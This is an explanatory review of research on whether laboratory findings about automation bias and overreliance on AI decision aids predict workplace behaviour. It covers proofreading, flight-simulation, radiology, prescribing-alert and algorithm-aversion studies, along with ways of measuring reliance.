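# Do laboratory findings on overreliance predict how people use AI decision aids at work?

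## What is overreliance, and why is it hard to see outside the laboratory?

A decision aid gives a person a recommendation, a score or an alert but leaves the decision to them. Examples include spell-checkers, hospital programs that warn doctors about dangerous pairs of drugs, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and the risk scores that some judges read before they decide on bail. Overreliance means following an aid when it is wrong and the person would have done better without it. Underreliance means rejecting an aid when it is right and following it would have improved the decision.

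Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, encountered overreliance early in cockpits. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the phrase "automation bias" to a study of pilots in a simulated flight, and much of the evidence since has come from simulators, online tasks and sets of old medical images. In those settings the researchers know which advice is wrong, often because they made it wrong on purpose. Managers in a hospital, court or company can see what the aid recommended and what the employee did, but they have to guess which recommendations were wrong.

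### One letter, two kinds of error

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, gave 33 undergraduates a one-page business letter to proofread. CBS News reported that half used Microsoft Word, with its red and green underlining, and half worked without it. The software handled plain misspellings well. But in two examples from The Daily Northwestern (2003), it did not flag "Web sight" and it suggested changing a correct "managers" to "manager's". A student who leaves "Web sight" in the letter because Word did not underline it makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A student who adds the needless apostrophe makes a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the aid advised it.

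Students with high verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, averaged five errors without the software and 16 with it, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Lower scorers went from 12.3 to 17. The better proofreaders had more room to get worse because they would have caught most of the mistakes on their own. But the study was small, with 33 people in four groups, and its test letter contained the sort of mistakes Word misses, so it is a poor guide to ordinary letters, which may contain none.

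Automation bias, the tendency behind both errors, is letting an automated cue replace one's own checking of the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, use the term for a tendency to over-rely on automation, which covers both the habit and its result. Separating the two is useful because a student who stops reading carefully once the underlining appears has the habit in every paragraph, but it leads to errors only in the paragraphs where Word is wrong. A related term, complacency, refers to lax monitoring. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency occurs when a manual task competes with the automated one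 for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners.

Alberdi and colleagues argue that words like "complacency" blame the operator, and that "over-reliance" misdescribes some of the ways people do worse with a computer's help. They studied software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. Earlier studies had found it useful or harmless on average, but the team found that it had reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on others, and that even readers who said they mistrusted the tool could make the added errors. They propose several explanations. A reader who has to explain away many false marks has less time to search the rest of the image, and may miss a cancer without having followed any advice. Another reader may see a faint shadow that would have led her, working alone, to call the woman back for tests, but let it go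 because the software doesn't mark it. Only the second reader has relied on the aid, so training people not to trust the computer would not help the first.

There is also a dispute about whether to judge reliance by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, where accepting advice is appropriate if the advice proves correct, from strategy-graded reliance, where accepting it is appropriate if the aid could be expected to do better than the person. If someone is right 80% of the time, has an aid that is right 95% of the time, and cannot tell its good advice from its bad, always following the aid is the sensible strategy. The aid will still be wrong one time in 20, and an outcome-graded measure will count most of those cases as overreliance. The plain definition of overreliance is outcome-graded, which is right for counting harm but poor for assigning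 blame.

### How experimenters measure reliance

The basic tool is the planted error, wrong advice that experimenters insert so that they know when following it is a mistake. Skitka gives an example in *Automation*, a report on work for NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the monitor stayed silent on six that needed action, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Skitka had told the students that the monitor could fail and that the gauges never did.

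The aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for students without the monitor. The aided students also carried out 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of them carried out all six. They did this even though they underestimated the monitor's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aided group still got more right overall, 88.67 events out of 100 against 83.68, because it gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events where the monitor worked and only about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The experiment is therefore evidence of strong automation bias, but also evidence that the aid was useful.

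People miss things without a monitor too, so we can attribute the 2.44 misses to the monitor only by comparing them with the unaided group's 0.18. Many experiments have lacked such a comparison. Lyell and Coiera's (2017) literature review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

Experimenters choose how often the advice is wrong, and they tend to choose a high rate because a study with two errors in 40 cases would have little to measure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility,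 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review says the study has strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures directly to practice.

A second method is to ask for an answer before the advice and again after it. The pair of answers allows several measures:

- The switch rate (or switch fraction) is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice.
- The weight of advice does the same job for numerical estimates. It divides the distance that a person moved by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.75.
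- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the aid's output, whatever the cause. It can be calculated without knowing the person's first answer, which makes it easy to collect but weak as evidence, as the table shows. The table lists the six common combinations, adapted from a scheme in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), and adds what an ordinary workplace record would contain for each.

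| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened | Entry in a workplace log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement, perhaps with no influence | Accepted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The aid corrected the person | Accepted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Accepted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A shared mistake | Accepted |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified override | Overridden |
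| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Overridden |

Even experimenters disagree about the fourth row. The traditional count treats it as overreliance because the person ended up with the aid's wrong answer. Critics reply that the person already had the wrong answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional count and ten used a newer one that includes only cases where the person and the aid initially disagreed.

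Twenty of the 22 studies used the two-answer method, which requires people to work out an answer before they see the advice. At work, the advice is often on the screen from the start, and the person may never form a separate opinion. The procedure that gives the most exact laboratory measure may therefore itself reduce automation bias. Twenty of the studies also relied on novices or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

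Asking people how much they rely on an aid is cheaper, and employers can do it too, but the answers match behaviour only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the questionnaire accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in behaviour. Alberdi and colleagues cite older studies in which trust ratings strongly predicted how often operators used a tool. Both findings can be true, since people can use a tool often without following it when it is wrong.

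### What a workplace records

Workplaces record whether employees accepted the aid's recommendation or overrode it by recording a different decision, and sometimes they also record outcomes. They seldom record what the employee would have decided alone, which is needed to tell the first four rows of the table apart.

Even whether a clinician "accepted" an alert depends on how a study defines acceptance. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, which covers 96 alerts for preventive care and chronic disease, scores a response as 1 if the alert led to an action such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis, and as 0 if the clinician only acknowledged, deferred or dismissed it. The rule is sensible, but a doctor who had meant to order the test anyway scores 1, and one who dismisses the alert and raises the matter with the patient a week later would presumably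 score 0.

Overrides are just as ambiguous. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of how hospital software burdens nurses, states that an override is not the same as fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. The clinician may have seen the same message an hour ago, or may know something about the patient that is not in the software. Outcomes are of limited help because they arrive late and only for some cases. If the aid and the doctor both miss a tumour, the record looks the same as a correct all-clear until the patient falls ill.

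### Agreement without influence

Suppose an AI labels scans negative or positive, and 98% of the scans it labels negative are healthy. Among those scans, a radiologist who never sees the AI's output clears 97% of the healthy ones and misses 15% of the diseased ones. The radiologist therefore agrees with about 95% of the AI's negative labels. These figures are invented, but similar rates of agreement do occur in radiology departments that use AI.

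Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans that an AI called negative, without seeing the AI's results. Of these, 980 are healthy, and she clears 97% of them, about 951. The other 20 show disease, and she misses three. She has called 954 scans negative, so she agrees with the AI on about 95% of them. A manager who sees 95% agreement in the log therefore can't tell whether she relies on the AI. This calculation assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If both tend to miss the same faint lesions and she misses half of the 20, agreement without any influence rises to 96%.

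The same radiologist can seem to defy the AI when it flags disease. Suppose the AI flags another 1,000 scans, of which 200 are truly diseased, as may easily happen where disease is rare. On her own, she would flag 170 of the diseased scans and 24 of the healthy ones. She therefore "overrides" the AI in about 81% of cases, again without having seen its output. Prevalence, meaning how often the condition occurs among the cases seen, explains much of both results. Where few scans show disease, almost any competent reader will agree with almost any competent machine's all-clears.

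A rise in agreement after the AI goes live is only slightly more informative. Suppose agreement on the 1,000 AI-negative scans goes from 954 to 970. Before the change, the radiologist had raised 29 false alarms and caught 17 cases of disease that the AI missed. The 16 new agreements may all be false alarms she no longer raises, which spares healthy people a needle or a second scan, or they may equally be 16 of the 17 cases she used to catch. The agreement rate is 97% either way, so it doesn't show which change occurred.

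*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In symbols, this is Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H], where a is the final decision, y^AI is the AI's recommendation and y^H is the decision the person would have made without the AI. The measure is undefined when y^AI and y^H match, so only about 46 of the 1,000 scans carry any information about reliance, and no one can identify them from a log.

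### Correct answers lost and gained

Whether an aid does harm on balance depends on four numbers. Let q be the share of advice that is wrong and a the person's accuracy without help. Let f be the chance that a person who would have been right yields to wrong advice, and g the chance that a person who would have been wrong accepts a right correction. For 1,000 yes-or-no decisions:

Correct answers lost = 1,000 × q × a × f

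Correct answers gained = 1,000 × (1 − q) × (1 − a) × g

The first line counts the cases in which the advice is wrong and the person follows it but would have been right without it. The second counts the cases in which the advice is right and the person follows it but would have been wrong without it. In an experiment with two possible answers, g is the relative AI reliance and f is one minus the relative self-reliance.

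Suppose the person is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), yields to wrong advice 60% of the time (f = 0.6) and accepts half of the right corrections (g = 0.5). An f of 0.6 is plausible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on whether explanations improve the use of AI advice, participants overrode wrong advice in only 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them.

| Share of wrong advice | Lost | Gained | Right without the aid | Right with the aid | Aid alone |
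|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 144 | 70 | 800 | 726 | 700 |
| 5% | 24 | 95 | 800 | 871 | 950 |

People behave identically in the two rows, but the aid does harm in one and helps in the other because its error rate differs. With these values of a, f and g, the aid does more harm than good when more than about 17% of its advice is wrong. The mammogram study planted errors in 30% of cases, well above that threshold, and many organisations would refuse to buy an aid with an error rate above 17%.

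The lower row also shows the contradiction that led Guo and colleagues to their definition. By the usual count this person overrelies badly, since she accepts 60% of the wrong advice in cases she would have got right herself. But she gets 871 answers right with the aid, and the aid alone would have got 950. She and the aid disagree in 230 cases. The aid is right in 190 of these, but she sides with it in only 119. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, she should side with it every time, so on their definition she underrelies. In the upper row she sides with the aid about as often, in 56% of disagreements against 52% in the lower row, but there the aid is usually wrong, so she overrelies. Guo and colleagues therefore split a person's shortfall into two parts: what she loses by following the aid too often or too seldom, and what she loses by following it in the wrong cases. Telling her how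 accurate the aid is may correct the first, but correcting the second requires something that makes her look harder at each case.

The formula treats f and g as fixed, but they probably change with q. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which reports an experiment on prescribing software, notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. In the lower row, a rise in f has a limited effect. If f climbs from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss goes from 24 answers to 36, and even if users follow all the wrong advice, they lose only 40 answers against 95 gained. A fall in g is more dangerous, and it can happen through alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. If g drops to 0.1, with f still at 0.6, the user gains 19 answers and loses 24, ending up slightly worse off with an aid that is right 95% of the time.

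The formula also assumes that the aid errs as often on cases the person finds easy as on hard ones, which has to be checked each time. It gives every answer equal weight, but a patient would not accept 24 missed cancers in exchange for 95 avoided false alarms. Where the stakes differ, each kind of error needs a separate calculation.

### What different field studies can show

No hospital will let researchers plant wrong advice in the care of real patients, so field researchers have to find f, g or the net result by other methods. Some of these are much more informative than others.

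Raw logs are the weakest evidence of overreliance. They show how often people agree with or override an aid, but people may agree because the aid influenced them or because they had reached the same conclusion themselves. Audits of overrides are a little better, because clinicians check the patient's chart and judge whether the override made sense. These audits can be careful. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, a researcher and then an attending physician reviewed 300 overrides against set criteria. Their agreement was excellent (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements.

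An audit can show that overrides that look like disregard in a log were appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides to be appropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most, so the percentage may not hold for everyone. A larger limit is that an audit of overrides covers only the last two rows of the earlier table, so it can find underreliance but not overreliance, which occurs among accepted alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* covered both, with 200 overridden and 182 non-overridden alerts for 20 medications. Reviewers found only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the alerts that physicians let stand were irrelevant. Letting them stand may or may not have done harm, but an audit of overrides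 alone would have missed all of them. The medications were chosen because physicians often overrode their alerts, so the share of relevant alerts is probably lower than it is for medications in general.

Organisations can also adjudicate disagreements, using independent experts or later test results to settle who was right each time the person and the aid differed. This shows whether staff improve on the aid when they disagree with it. It misses anyone who would have disagreed but gave way, because that case is recorded as an agreement. To account for such cases, someone has to record the person's opinion before she sees the advice, or run the aid silently for a while, storing its recommendations without showing them to anyone. A silent run measures how often people and the aid agree when the advice cannot influence them.

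In a staggered rollout, an organisation switches the aid on in different places at different times, and researchers compare places that have it with places still waiting. If managers chose the order, the first sites may be the keenest or the best staffed. Choosing the order by lottery largely removes this problem. Either way, the comparison measures the change in decisions or outcomes from all the ways an aid may help or hurt, including the exhausting false marks that Alberdi and colleagues describe.

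A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control, such as a software fault, that lets them separate cause and effect. If an alert stops working for some weeks and nobody notices, the situation resembles a laboratory study that deliberately leaves out some alerts, but with real staff and real consequences. This can be the best field evidence of what people do when an aid fails. However, the fault has to happen to be unrelated to the difficulty of the cases, and somebody has to find out afterwards what the right decisions would have been.

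Randomised trials are the strongest evidence on whether an aid does more good than harm, because chance decides who has it. But they can miss effects that develop with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool repeatedly. They separate the immediate effect, which is what the aid does the first time a person sees it, from the habituation effect, which is the difference that earlier exposure makes. The two add up to the full effect of deployment. Suppose that a new aid adds four correct decisions per 100 at first and that months of use then take away six. A short trial would report a benefit, even though people would eventually make two fewer correct decisions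 per 100 than they would without the aid. The skilling effect compares people who lose the aid after long use with people who never had it, and so can show whether long-term users have forgotten how to manage alone.

Wang and Baiocchi also show that a common shortcut, switching the aid on or off at random for each case, gives biased estimates when people carry habits from one case to the next. Someone who has grown lazy with the aid on does not become vigilant as soon as it is turned off. The researchers propose randomly assigning people to have the aid throughout, to never have it, or to start or stop using it on different dates. This design estimates the aid's overall effect, but by itself it does not show how often people followed wrong advice, because a gain of 95 correct answers per 1,000 can hide a loss of 24.

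### Four things that "predict" can mean

An experiment might find that people accept wrong advice 60% of the time, that novices do so more often than experts, and that people do worse with the aid than without it. Whether each finding predicts behaviour at work is a separate question.

Laboratory findings predict the direction of the effect if people at work also make some mistakes because of the aid that they would not have made alone. This is the weakest claim, and a single well-documented software fault can support it. The findings predict the size of the effect if the rate at work is near 60% rather than 5%. This is open to doubt because laboratory sessions are short, errors are frequent and participants are unpractised, though these conditions may not all push the rate in the same direction.

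An experiment may also predict which people and conditions show more overreliance. It could be wrong about the 60% but right that novices are more prone to overreliance than experts, and a hospital deciding whom to train first would need only that comparison. Field records can mislead here too. Novices may accept more advice than experts because they make more mistakes that need correcting.

The net outcome is whether people with the aid decide better or worse than people without it. Most buyers and regulators care about this outcome, but it is the one an experiment with planted errors is least able to settle. Even if f and g were exactly the same in the workplace, the net outcome could change sign, as it does between the two rows of the second table. This is because the experimenters chose q to suit their study, while the aid's real error rate depends on the cases it handles at work.

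## What have laboratory and vignette experiments found?

In November 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a simulated-flight experiment on whether automation biases decision-making. Many later experiments share its design, in which an aid is usually right but makes a few planted errors that other information on the screen could expose. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that aided students carried out about 65% of the automated monitor's wrong instructions. They also missed about 41% of the events on which the monitor stayed silent, while unaided students missed 3%. There is no comparison figure for the 65% because the unaided students received no instructions.

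In a questionnaire after the flights, students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility had carried out more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), and students who thought it often gave bad instructions had carried out fewer (−0.44). These correlations come from 39 students who had already finished the task, so their answers may describe how they used the monitor rather than why they used it that way.

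Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Some were told they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges, some were told they must, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction. Only the lesson about errors helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after the order to check everything. The lesson did not reduce missed events, and neither the on-screen reminder nor a second crew member made a detectable difference to either error. The experiment had only 96 crews across 12 combinations of conditions, though, so it could have failed to detect a modest benefit.

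### How much wrong advice adds to ordinary error

Goddard and colleagues looked for a comparable effect in medicine. Their search found 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria and only four were similar enough to pool, according to Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). In three of the four, doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, health professionals looked for mistakes in orders for children's drug infusions, which were either computer-generated or handwritten. Across the four studies, when the computer's output was wrong, people who saw it were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who did not (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

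That percentage is relative to an error rate that was already high. People made errors in 172 of 407 decisions (42%) without the computer's output and in 231 of 427 (54%) with it. Wrong advice therefore added about 12 errors per 100 decisions. People would have got 58 of those 100 right alone, so f, the chance that someone who would have been right yields to wrong advice, is roughly 12/58, or 0.2. This assumes that wrong advice never led anyone to the right answer by accident. The figure is far below the 65% from the simulated flights.

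Goddard calls the calculation small and indicative, and one ECG study from 1995 accounts for 43% of its weight. In another, 30 doctors supplied 180 readings in each condition. The calculation treats readings by the same doctor as independent, so the interval is probably too narrow. But the errors were not trivial. In the third ECG study, 17 of 56 residents (doctors in specialist training) who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who read the tracing alone.

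Goddard also describes four studies that recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer system. Clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. These rates can't be compared directly with the 65% because they are shares of all cases, including those in which the system pointed to the right answer and those in which the clinician was wrong at first. In Westbrook's study, 29% of answers were right beforehand and 50% afterwards, while 7% of cases went from right to wrong. Clinicians therefore abandoned nearly a quarter of their initially right answers. They also corrected wrong answers in about 28% of cases, so the system improved their accuracy overall.

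### Physicians with the evidence in front of them

Doctors at work see how some of their patients fare, and this might teach them that an aid is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this idea with 223 physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a vignette study (one in which participants decide about written or hypothetical cases). Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", and decided whether to give each one a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician saw this label before each decision and learned immediately afterwards whether the patient had recovered.

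Recovery rates were the same whatever a patient's label. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group of patients from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

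| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, each physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients with the low-sensitivity label. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the label led to roughly five fewer recoveries per physician. Neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability predicted how they treated patients.

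The ratings suggest that physicians may have missed the evidence because they judged the drugs by how many treated patients got better. That share was about 70%, close to the average rating in both experiments. Judging a drug's effect also requires knowing how many patients would have recovered untreated, and physicians who followed the label collected little evidence on that. They gave the working drug to about 27 of the 30 patients with the high-sensitivity label, which left only three untreated patients for comparison. Vinas and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which the label leads physicians to give more doses, so they see more recoveries after treatment and credit the drug. With the useless drug, physicians who gave more doses to the low-sensitivity group did rate it as more effective for that group (a correlation of 0.57), although the design cannot prove which came first.

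No group of physicians worked without labels, and people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, so the experiments do not show that the AI caused the whole mistake. The label can explain only the difference between the two groups of patients, about 20 points on the scale. The physicians also arguably behaved sensibly, since they knew nothing about the disease and are trained to respect established classifications. Vinas and colleagues accept that deference may be reasonable under such uncertainty, but reply that the recoveries should at least have changed the ratings of the drug. That seems right for the useless drug, though a physician who knew the disease would have had other grounds for doubt.

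Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians a more familiar task. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was inaccurate for two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

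Accuracy was much lower on the cases with wrong advice, by 40 points for radiologists and 38 points for the other physicians. The supposed source of the advice did not affect accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. So the main finding concerns advice in general, and a hospital would face the same problem if it replaced the AI with a confident colleague.

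Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% rejected the advice both times. Among the other physicians, the shares were 42% and 17%. Gaube and colleagues conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible, but two cases are too few to show this. The radiologists got about half of the wrongly advised cases right. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of getting each case right, a quarter would have failed both times and a quarter would have succeeded both times, which is close to what happened. A hospital therefore could not use such a two-case test to choose whom to retrain.

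Gaube and colleagues also had no group that read the X-rays without advice. Some physicians working alone would have misread at least one of the two cases that came with wrong advice, so the 40-point drop combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice.

### People who reject good advice

Psychologists have separately asked why people refuse help from algorithms that would serve them well, a question that came partly from business. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms by Sanders and Manrodt, in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. The survey alone cannot show that the algorithms reduced errors, since better-run firms may be quicker to adopt them.

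In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their earnings to an algorithm's future forecasts or to a human's. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

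*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports experiments in which people estimated numbers from a picture and forecast the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. Lay people moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who made forecasts regularly, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

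The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues measured how far people move towards advice according to its supposed source, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured how people respond after seeing the adviser make mistakes. The weakening that Logg and colleagues found may be more relevant to work, because an employee with a decision aid is usually comparing its answer with her own. A person can also underrely on an aid without abandoning it, by always moving only slightly towards advice that is much better than her own guess.

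Algorithm aversion is harder to reconcile with the behavior of the physicians who treated Lyndsay syndrome, who kept following an algorithm even though its errors were in front of them. The difference may be how visible the errors were. A missed forecast is an obvious mistake. But when a patient labeled high-sensitivity fails to recover, that doesn't show the label was wrong, because some correctly labeled patients also fail to recover. The error was visible only in a comparison of dozens of patients. If this explanation holds, people will reject an aid that makes a few obvious mistakes but keep following one that is wrong about a whole class of cases in a way that is hard to notice.

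### Expertise, workload and false alarms

In most of these experiments, experts resisted wrong advice better than beginners did. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study did better than the other physicians. In the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced doctors did.

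Expertise can also reduce the benefit of an aid. The professionals studied by Logg and colleagues resisted good advice, and Goddard notes that inexperienced users, who are more easily misled, also improve most with an aid. Experts may therefore have both a lower f and a lower g, the chance that a person who would have been wrong accepts correct advice. They also make fewer mistakes to correct, so an aid that helps a novice may do little for an expert, even one who handles its errors well. Experience with the aid itself may not help either. Goddard cites a study by Bailey in which people monitored a system less carefully as they became familiar with it.

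Most of the evidence suggests that people rely more on decision aids when their workload is higher. Goddard explains that complex tasks and time pressure use up attention, so people lean on the aid to free some of it. Raees and Papangelis likewise report that people who lack expertise in a task rely more on AI as the task gets harder. But Xu found that performance improved on harder trials, perhaps because the difficulty prompted people to inspect the raw data more closely. Task difficulty also differs from time pressure, because a hard case may prompt someone to look again, but they have no time to do so on a busy shift.

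Goddard describes experiments in which people became complacent with highly but not perfectly reliable systems and stayed more alert with less reliable ones. One study, by Madhavan, puts the limit of this benefit at about 70% reliability, below which people perform worse or stop using the aid. This threshold is for overall reliability, not false alarms specifically, so the evidence here for an effect of false alarms is weaker than for the other effects.

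False alarms may also affect only part of a person's behaviour. Goddard cites Dixon's distinction between how people respond when an aid signals a problem and when it signals that all is well. Someone who has seen many false alarms has good reason to doubt the next warning, but may still trust the aid when it gives none. She could ignore its warnings and still fail to look for problems it had not flagged.

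### The conditions behind the numbers

The experiments differ in ways that affect how far their figures travel.

| Experiment | Participants | Cases per person | Share of wrong advice | Comparison with people who had no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's simulated flights | Students | 100 events | 12% | Yes, for missed events |
| Four studies pooled by Goddard | Doctors and other health professionals | Varied | Only wrong advice counted | Yes |
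| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists and other physicians | 8 | 25% | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | Physicians recruited online | 60 | Every label uninformative | No |

Three of the four entries used health professionals, which makes them better in that respect than much of the field. Novices and crowd workers dominate the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, and 45% of those studies set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The samples were a respectable size, at about 309 people on average, but included too few experts. Novices tend to defer to AI more than experts do, so such samples probably exaggerate overreliance among trained staff. One exception is *AI adoption by human experts* (2026), for which Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich recruited 372 Danish primary care physicians, from 21.5% of the country's clinics, to make decisions about vignettes of urinary tract infection.

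About a third of the reviewed studies simulated the AI, so the researchers made up its errors. These errors may be more plausible than a real system's mistakes, or so odd that any professional would catch them, and researchers can't tell which from the participants' results. In a study by Berner and colleagues, cited by Goddard, clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when the display made it prominent.

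Experiments often pack many decisions into a short session. Skitka's students handled 100 events in just over an hour, and the physicians treated 60 patients one after another. Such repetition may reduce vigilance, as it does on a long shift, but an hour cannot reproduce months of use. Participants have little chance to learn an aid's particular weaknesses, or to hear from a colleague that it performs poorly on one type of case. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time.

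In most experiments, mistakes harmed nobody. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and Lyndsay syndrome is a fictional disease. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that their online format may have led physicians to review cases less carefully. Stakes do seem to matter. Raees and Papangelis report that people overrely less when a right answer is worth much more to them, as when they might send an unprofessional email to a boss. Goddard found mixed evidence on accountability. In two studies, people whom the researchers held accountable were more vigilant. In a third, this made no difference, though people who felt accountable anyway made fewer errors. Incentives do not prevent every misjudgement, since Dietvorst and colleagues' participants still chose the worse forecaster when they had money at stake.

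### Seven effects to test in the field

1. People yield to wrong advice. The estimates run from about a fifth of the answers that people would otherwise have got right, in the pooled medical studies, to 65% of the wrong instructions in Skitka's flights.
2. People miss what a silent aid misses. A software fault that silences an aid for a while can test this.
3. Expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. Field data have to show that senior staff resist wrong advice in particular, because they may simply take less advice of any kind.
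4. People drop an aid after they see it make a mistake. Use should fall after a conspicuous failure even if the aid's overall accuracy has not changed.
5. People ignore an aid that gives many false alarms. Dismissing a false alarm is correct, so the damage lies in the true alarms that people dismiss along with the false ones.
6. Heavier load raises reliance. Staff should agree with wrong advice more often when they are busy, on cases of similar difficulty.
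7. People give good advice too little weight. The sign of this is a set of overrides that left decisions worse than the aid's recommendations would have done.

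## Why do clinicians override most computer alerts when experiments show them obeying?

Hospital software logs its alerts and how prescribers respond, so researchers can compare a large field record with laboratory experiments on the same task. The results seem to contradict each other. In a simulated prescribing system, medical students followed nearly two-thirds of false alerts. In two Riyadh hospitals, doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts, as Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

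### From rule to logged reason

A prescribing alert starts as a rule that connects a drug to some fact about the patient. The Harvard-affiliated practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had about 5,000 rules for pairs of drugs that interact, which a hospital committee had reviewed. When a prescriber enters an order, the software compares it with the patient's list of current medicines. If a rule matches, the response depends on the danger:

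- Level 1 covers life-threatening interactions. The prescriber cannot continue without stopping one of the drugs.
- Level 2 covers interactions likely to cause serious injury. A pop-up lets the prescriber cancel the order or override the alert, and an override requires a reason from a short list, such as "will monitor as recommended".
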